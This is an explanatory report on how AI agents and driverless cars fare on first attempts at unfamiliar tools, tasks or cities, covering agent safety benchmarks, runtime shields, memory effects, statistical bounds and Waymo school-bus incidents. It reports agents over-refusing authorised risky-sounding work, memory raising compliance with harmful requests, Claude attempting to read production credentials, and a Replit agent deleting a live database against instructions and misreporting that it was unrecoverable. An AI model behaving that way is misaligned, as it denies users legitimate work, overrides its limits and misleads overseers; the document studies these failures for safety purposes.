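The best models almost never took the forbidden action, even though nothing in the request warned them. They recognised the danger from evidence they found while working, which is encouraging for the first use of a tool. But they also failed at much of the risky-sounding work they were allowed to do, from 41% for Kimi K3 to 71% for GPT-5.5. In 16 of the 17 systems, the most common failure within a matched pair was to handle the forbidden task safely but fail the authorised one. The model in the last row, whose developers had removed its tendency to refuse, made the opposite error.

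The software around the model matters too. OpenClaw is an agent program that pushes the model to keep acting until it finishes. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the authorised tasks that sounded risky when it ran in OpenClaw, and its safety on forbidden tasks was unchanged.

Yang and colleagues then trained a second, smaller model to correct the agent's reasoning just before each action. If the agent writes "this deletes files, so I must refuse" after seeing the owner's approval, the corrector rewrites the thought and the agent chooses its action again. Across ten systems, this raised completion of risky-sounding authorised tasks by 18.2 points on average and safety on the forbidden ones by 5.4. GPT-5.5's completion rate doubled to 57.8%. Its safety did not fall on routine-sounding forbidden tasks, but it fell from 99.4% to 95.5% over all four versions.

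The corrector acts before any mistake, but it depends on evidence the agent has found by then. An agent that lists the shared folder before calling sync will see the team's files, but if it calls sync immediately, the corrector has only the tool's name and the request to work from.

### Remembering past violations

A memory of earlier mistakes can't help with the first one, but it can keep later agents from repeating it. *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory* (Liu, 2026) shows this in a small simulation. When a tool call fails or breaks a rule, a search program looks for the shortest rule that would have blocked the bad calls without blocking good ones. The new rule is signed with the operator's key, and later groups of agents load it. After the first disaster with sync, the rule might block any sync to a folder that holds files missing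 from the source.

The first generation of agents made 10.2 unsafe attempts on average, the second 1.1 and the fifth 0.05. None did harm, because a separate validator checked every call before it ran. When Liu removed the memory, there were still no breaches, but the cost per success rose by 15%. When he removed the validator, agents carried out 28.6 unsafe actions per run. In this system, the validator provides the safety, including on the first call, and memory saves the effort of blocking the same call again.

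Other kinds of memory can make an agent less safe. Many agents store summaries of tasks they have completed and look up the most relevant ones when a new task arrives. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, filled such memories with only harmless tasks, then gave seven models harmful requests. All seven became less safe on each of three benchmarks. On a set of harmful browser tasks, the share carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

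Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the memories, which is mostly how to get things done and hardly ever when to stop. For example, after fifty successful copies, an agent's notes on sync may contain only "call sync, then confirm that the photos arrived". GPT-4o's rate was 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, so longer input was not the cause. The decline began within the first few dozen tasks.

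This seems to conflict with the finding that ordinary warm-up tasks make agents refuse more often. The results may differ because a warm-up keeps the whole conversation, whereas these memories keep instructions for succeeding at similar tasks. Nobody appears to have compared the two on the same agents.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found an even larger effect in a coding agent built on a Qwen model. After the agent built up a memory, its refusals of harmful instructions fell by 45% and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, storing refusals as well as successes helped, but the agents then refused more harmless tasks.

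An agent can also lose safety lessons it has learned. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent which tidies its memory according to task success may merge, overwrite or delete a safety entry, leaving no record of the limit. Liu's system keeps its rules in a separate store and requires a person's approval to remove any rule about data deletion. It drops a low-risk rule after 100 safe trials in a sandbox. A call that does harm 1% of the time would pass that test 37% of the time, so the low-risk label has to be right.

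### Checking each call against written rules

A rule check on tool calls is a kind of shield, so it can work from the first call, but only if it has a correct description of what each action does. In *ShieldAgent* (2025), the checker turns the proposed action into statements that are true or false, then retrieves the rules that concern those statements and checks whether the action complies with them. For an unconfirmed delete command, "this action removes files" is true and "the user has confirmed" is false, so a rule that requires confirmation before removing files blocks the call. A sync command can also remove files, but if the checker's description of it omits this, the checker may mark the first statement false and let the call through.

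Operators can reduce this risk by treating every tool as destructive until someone has classified it. The first call to sync would then need confirmation regardless of the tool's description, but so would many calls to harmless tools.

An agent can also recover from a blocked call if the session continues. In *ToolSafe* (2026), a guard model examines each call before it runs and gives the agent its reasons, so the agent can try something else. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds a shield for a simulated file system from 4,000 recorded sessions of a scripted agent. The shield also worked as a filter for language models that it had no records of. In one case, a model tried to change the permissions on a protected folder without confirmation. The shield blocked the call and prompted the model again, and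 the model then got the confirmation. The shield does not carry over to new tools, however, because someone has to record how a tool behaves and decide which of its effects count as destructive.

Blocking forbidden calls does not seem to make agents more careful. Cartagena and Teixeira detected no difference in how often models attempted these calls with enforcement on or off, though they could have missed a difference of less than about 10 points. Enforcement did reduce leaks of personal data, by 6 to 31 points depending on the model. In one session, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle" permission. The controls blocked the calls. A newly connected tool may have no such controls, and an agent that relies on them would then carry out the harmful action.

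Checking each call separately can also miss harm that several calls cause together. Dai and colleagues describe a user who asks for one function that returns a delete command and another that returns the name of the top-level folder. The user then asks the agent to run the two together, so no single request contains the full command.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Mistakes with an unfamiliar tool matter most when nobody can reverse them. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to detect irreversible actions automatically. *Small agents should know what their tools do* mentions one approach that learns from the order of events. If a system often sees a full folder followed by an empty one, and never the reverse, it can infer that emptying a folder is probably permanent. This approach needs many observations of an action, which an agent does not have for a tool it has never used.

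A sandbox only shows the agent how a tool behaves in the situations the sandbox contains. If the test folders hold only files that the agent has just put there, sync deletes nothing and the agent records it as safe. Suppose instead that each test has a 10% chance of including a file that exists only in the destination, which sync would delete. Ten tests would still all miss the deletion with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A real folder may also have other users, different permissions or automatic links to other systems, which the sandbox doesn't reproduce.

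Emulated tools are also much less useful for discovering unknown side effects than for testing whether an agent stops at a danger the designers wrote into the scenario. In the experiments of Bonagiri and colleagues and in AgentBoundary, a language model generates a made-up result for each call. If the model has only the description "keeps two folders up to date", its output may well show a successful copy with nothing lost.

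Operators can instead make the first real call reversible. They can save a copy of the shared folder before the agent runs sync, or use the tool's preview mode, if it has one, to list the changes without making them. They can also set the tool's permissions so that it can add files but not remove them. The first sync would then fail with an error message about deletion, and the agent would learn what the tool does without the team losing any files. A saved copy cannot undo a bank transfer or bring back an email that someone has read, so the agent needs confirmation before its first call to those tools.

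## How often do first attempts fail, and how well can we know?

An operator who has taken these precautions may still want to know how often an agent's first call to a new tool does harm. A short run of clean results is weak evidence. Suppose a system fails on its first attempt at a new task with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance that it gets through $n$ new tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

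$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean first attempts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A system that fails almost one time in ten could therefore still complete 30 tasks without a failure. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tasks without a failure, or 473 tasks if one of them fails.

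Experiments on real robots are near the top of the table. The race car experiment in SOOPER had five runs, so even if every first episode had stayed within the limit, the failure rate could still be 45%. The walking robot trained with SPiDR completed ten trials without falling, but its failure rate could still be 26%. These robots may be far safer than that, but there were too few runs to show it.

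### Fifty episodes on one task contain one first attempt

Suppose a system runs for 50 episodes on each of 10 new tasks without a violation. Only the first episode on each task begins without data from that task, so for first attempts $n$ is 10 and the bound is 26%. Setting $n = 500$ would give a bound of 0.6%, but 490 of those episodes come after the system has had a chance to learn.

The extra episodes also add less than they seem to about later performance, because episodes on the same task tend to turn out alike. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two episodes on one task, then $k$ episodes on each of $m$ tasks carry about as much information about the average failure rate as

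$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent episodes. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 500 episodes are worth about 20.

Researchers could instead erase what the system has learned after each episode and let it try each task 50 times from scratch. That would give 500 first attempts, but still at only ten tasks. Suppose each task takes place in a different room, and one room in twenty has an obstacle where the system always steps first. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten rooms has such an obstacle, and then no number of restarts will reveal the problem. The same caution applies to the cold-start figures for language agents, since 400 harmful requests spread over 16 environments are less informative about a seventeenth than one request from each of 400 environments would be.

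### Counting earlier tasks as evidence

A designer usually also has records from earlier tasks, and can use them to form beliefs about the failure rate. A Beta distribution, Beta($a$, $b$), can describe these beliefs, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. Each failure adds 1 to $a$ and each success adds 1 to $b$. The starting point Beta(1, 1) treats every failure rate as equally likely.

Suppose a system did not fail in its first attempts at 270 earlier tasks or at 30 new ones. If each earlier task counts as a fraction $w$ of a new one, the posterior for the failure rate on new tasks is Beta(1, $1 + 270w + 30$). The table shows how much this estimate depends on $w$. Its last column gives the estimated failure rate if the system instead fails in three of the first five new tasks.

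| Weight of an earlier task, $w$ | 95% upper bound after 30 clean new tasks | Mean estimate after 3 failures in 5 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 12% |
| 0 | 9.2% | 57% |

At full weight, the old records count as much as 270 results on new tasks. But they keep the estimated failure rate at 1.4% even when the system has just failed three times out of five. The designer cannot work out the right value of $w$ from the 270 clean results, because they contain no information about the new tasks. The designer has to know how the old and new tasks differ, or have seen enough earlier changes of task to learn how well old records predict new results.

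In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) tries to learn such weights for insurers of driverless cars. The model forecasts the crash rate in a new city from Waymo's record in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and gives more weight to cities with similar streets, pedestrian numbers and human crash histories. For Denver, the forecast before any local driving is 0.98 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.20 to 3.9. A first million miles would lower it to 0.65 if there were no crashes and raise it to 1.76 if there were three. Miami's range is much wider, from 0.05 to 11.3, so the same results would move its forecast further, to 0.30 with no crashes or 2.13 with three.

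The forecasts look too low. The four cities averaged 5.6 crashes per million miles by Jang's count, and the forecasts seem to omit the model's large adjustment for the software version in use. The similarity weights also remain unproven. When Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, the learned weights did no better than treating all cities as equally alike. In simulations, it took about twelve cities to detect the learned weights' advantage over a simpler measure of similarity in 80% of trials. The data contain 648 crashes but from only four cities, which is the same problem as having 500 episodes on ten tasks.

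### What published results leave out

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, reports violations during learning as a cost rate, the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. This is better than measuring only the final policy, but the first attempts barely affect it. Suppose that in a run of 10,000 episodes, the first ten each have a cost of 500 and the rest each have a cost of 25. The average cost per episode is about 25.5, compared with 25 if the first ten had been no worse than the rest.

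Shorter runs have the same problem to a lesser degree, as in the tables for A-Lag. Stricter measures only partly solve it. Wendl and colleagues reported the highest cost during learning, and Xu and Zhu reported the highest cost on any test task, but both figures are based on averages over several episodes, and neither gives the share of first episodes that broke the budget.

Estimating that share requires the number of distinct new tasks and the number of first episodes that went over budget. The largest overshoot would also help. Researchers usually have these figures already, because they record the cost of every episode to draw their learning curves.

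### Driverless cars in new cities

Driverless taxis enter cities one at a time, so their records could show whether a system does worse when it is new to a place. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not their mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does without mileage by comparing the kinds of crash that automated and human drivers have, but this can't show how often either crashes.

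Combining incident reports with mileage from another source is also unreliable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the number of incidents in an AI incident database by autonomous miles driven in California. The number of incidents rose slightly over time and the number per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant. The incidents also came from several jurisdictions, while the miles came only from California.

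Waymo publishes cumulative figures for five cities. The table covers driving with no human at the wheel up to June 2026 and compares crashes that injured anyone with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| City | Public service began | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
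| Los Angeles | 2023 | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2024 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

The newest cities do not have unusually high rates. Atlanta's rate is slightly lower than Los Angeles's, and Austin's is the lowest of the five. But these totals combine each city's first months with all later months, and in the older cities the first months are a tiny part of the total.

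IIHS comes closer to measuring a launch. It counted only crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall, but 4% above it in Austin. Driverless service began there in 2024, so the whole Austin sample comes from the first year of service. A difficult start could explain the higher rate, but so could chance, because the sample is small. By June 2025, Waymo had driven only 3.22 million driverless miles in Austin, according to figures published by EVMagz.

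Waymo's successive updates also allow a rough comparison of early and later driving. Multiplying rates by miles gives about 7 injury crashes in Austin's first 10.7 million miles, up to Waymo's December 2025 update, and about 4 in the next 10.3 million. If the true rate had stayed constant, a split at least this favourable to the later period would occur about 30% of the time. In Atlanta, the March 2026 update implies about 5 injury crashes in the first 5.4 million miles, and the June figures add about 2 in the next 3.2 million. The crash rate may have fallen in both cities, but the counts are too small to confirm it. Even the early rates were far below the human ones. In Austin's first 10.7 million miles, Waymo had 0.65 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.34 for human drivers.

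Waymo has driven too little in Atlanta, the newest city, to show that it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers there. It reports a 100% reduction because it had no such crash in 8.6 million miles. The rule of three, applied to miles instead of attempts, gives an upper bound of $3/8.6 = 0.35$ crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would average about 1.9 serious-injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time. In Austin, Waymo drove 21.1 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which gives an upper bound of 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17.

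Waymo (2025) reported no crashes in Atlanta up to June 2025, but it did not compare its record with human drivers' because it had driven so few miles there.

None of these figures isolates the first attempts in a city. They leave out supervised driving, which may include a car's first encounters with local streets. They also measure crashes, and a car can break a safety rule many times without hitting anything.

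### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. Waymo's system had already driven more than 100 million miles and was driving about two million more each week.

The fault seems to have come from new software rather than from Waymo's move to a new city, Atlanta. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September,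 and the first known incident followed on 22 September.

The change therefore created a new task for the cars on familiar streets, and their earlier mileage gave little indication of the risk. Basing confidence on that mileage was like giving earlier tasks full weight in the Beta calculation when they no longer resembled the new one.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no collisions. The violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's school district had documented 23 by late January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) added another from 25 March to its own investigation.

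At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. As the theory of mentors predicts, the protection a system gets from asking for help is limited by how well the helper judges the situation.

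In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not reached a finding and kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The same article quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

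Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so the fix did not end the violations. This does not show that the cars became more dangerous, because the fleet also drove many more miles after the fix. It drove roughly 18 million miles between the broad release and the end of the fix, and more than 90 million in the first half of 2026 alone. The rate per mile could have fallen sharply even as the count grew.

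The most important rate is violations per encounter with a stopped bus, but the public records do not include the number of encounters. Human drivers' violation counts are not a useful baseline either, because human drivers drove far more miles. School Bus Fleet reported that Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Comparing cities is also difficult because Austin's buses carry cameras that record violations. A city without such cameras may have just as many violations but report few.

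### Agents that deleted data

The best-known case of a coding agent destroying data happened on about the ninth day of a project, so it was not a first attempt in the ordinary sense. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. It also wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered.

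The agent had worked on this project for days, so the environment was not new to it, but the action may have been. Lemkin's account does not establish whether the agent had run a similar command on the live database before, or how much of the earlier work was still in its input. An agent that starts a fresh session can be encountering the database for the first time, even on the ninth day of a project.

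A case from the same month looks more like a first attempt. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and asked it to move some files to a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. When Windows moves a file to a folder that does not exist, it can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file, so each file overwrote the one before. Creating folders and moving files are among the most familiar commands a coding agent uses, so the mistake came from not knowing the state of this particular disk. Listing the destination before the first move would have shown that the folder did not exist.

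In late 2025, a user of another Google coding tool, Antigravity, reported that its agent had wiped an entire drive when asked to clear a project's cache. The product had been on the market for only about two weeks, but the task may not have been new to the agent. We can't tell from the user's report whether the agent had deleted files safely earlier in the project.

These cases became known because the people affected published them. They show that agents can destroy data both early and late in a project, but not which is more common. Nobody has published how many sessions involved an agent's first use of a destructive command, or how many involved a repeat use. An operator with complete logs could count both and then apply the same bounds as for any other first attempt.

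### Staged rollout

A staged rollout limits the harm a system can do while evidence accumulates. The operator starts with a few tasks, users or places, and expands the system's use only if the results are good enough.

Suppose a system fails on 5% of first attempts. If the operator gives it 1,000 new tasks at once, about 50 will fail. If the operator starts with 20 tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. Adding another 60 raises that chance to 98%, with about four failures expected in all 80. An operator who stops at the first failure will usually avoid most of the harm.

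The evidence from one stage supports only a limited increase in the next. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the probability that the next $m$ tasks are all clean after $n$ clean ones is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 30 clean tasks, the chance of no failures is 91% over the next 3 tasks, 51% over the next 30 and 9% over the next 300. A tenfold expansion is therefore likely to produce failures even after a perfect first stage. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does and whether someone can undo it. After its incident, Replit separated development databases from live ones, which reduced the harm of a failure without requiring the agent to fail less often.

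The early stages also have to include the dangerous situations. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach broad deployment, and the first known school bus incident came after that. The limited deployment may have involved too few stopped buses to reveal the fault. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 trips will probably not appear in the first 1,000, so the operator has to recreate it, for example on a closed track or in simulation.

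Operators must also act on failures quickly. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school-bus incident and the completion of the fix. Staging the fix left the fault in cars that had not yet received it. The last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, three days before the fix was complete.

An operator can cover such gaps by keeping the system away from the hazard. When Waymo found in 2026 that its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving after the discovery that its cars could enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's recall notice.

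Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a similar limit, to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient. The car that passed the bus on 12 January did so at 7:55 a.m. with no passenger, so a ban on all driving at those hours would have kept it off the road, but a ban on rides alone might not have.
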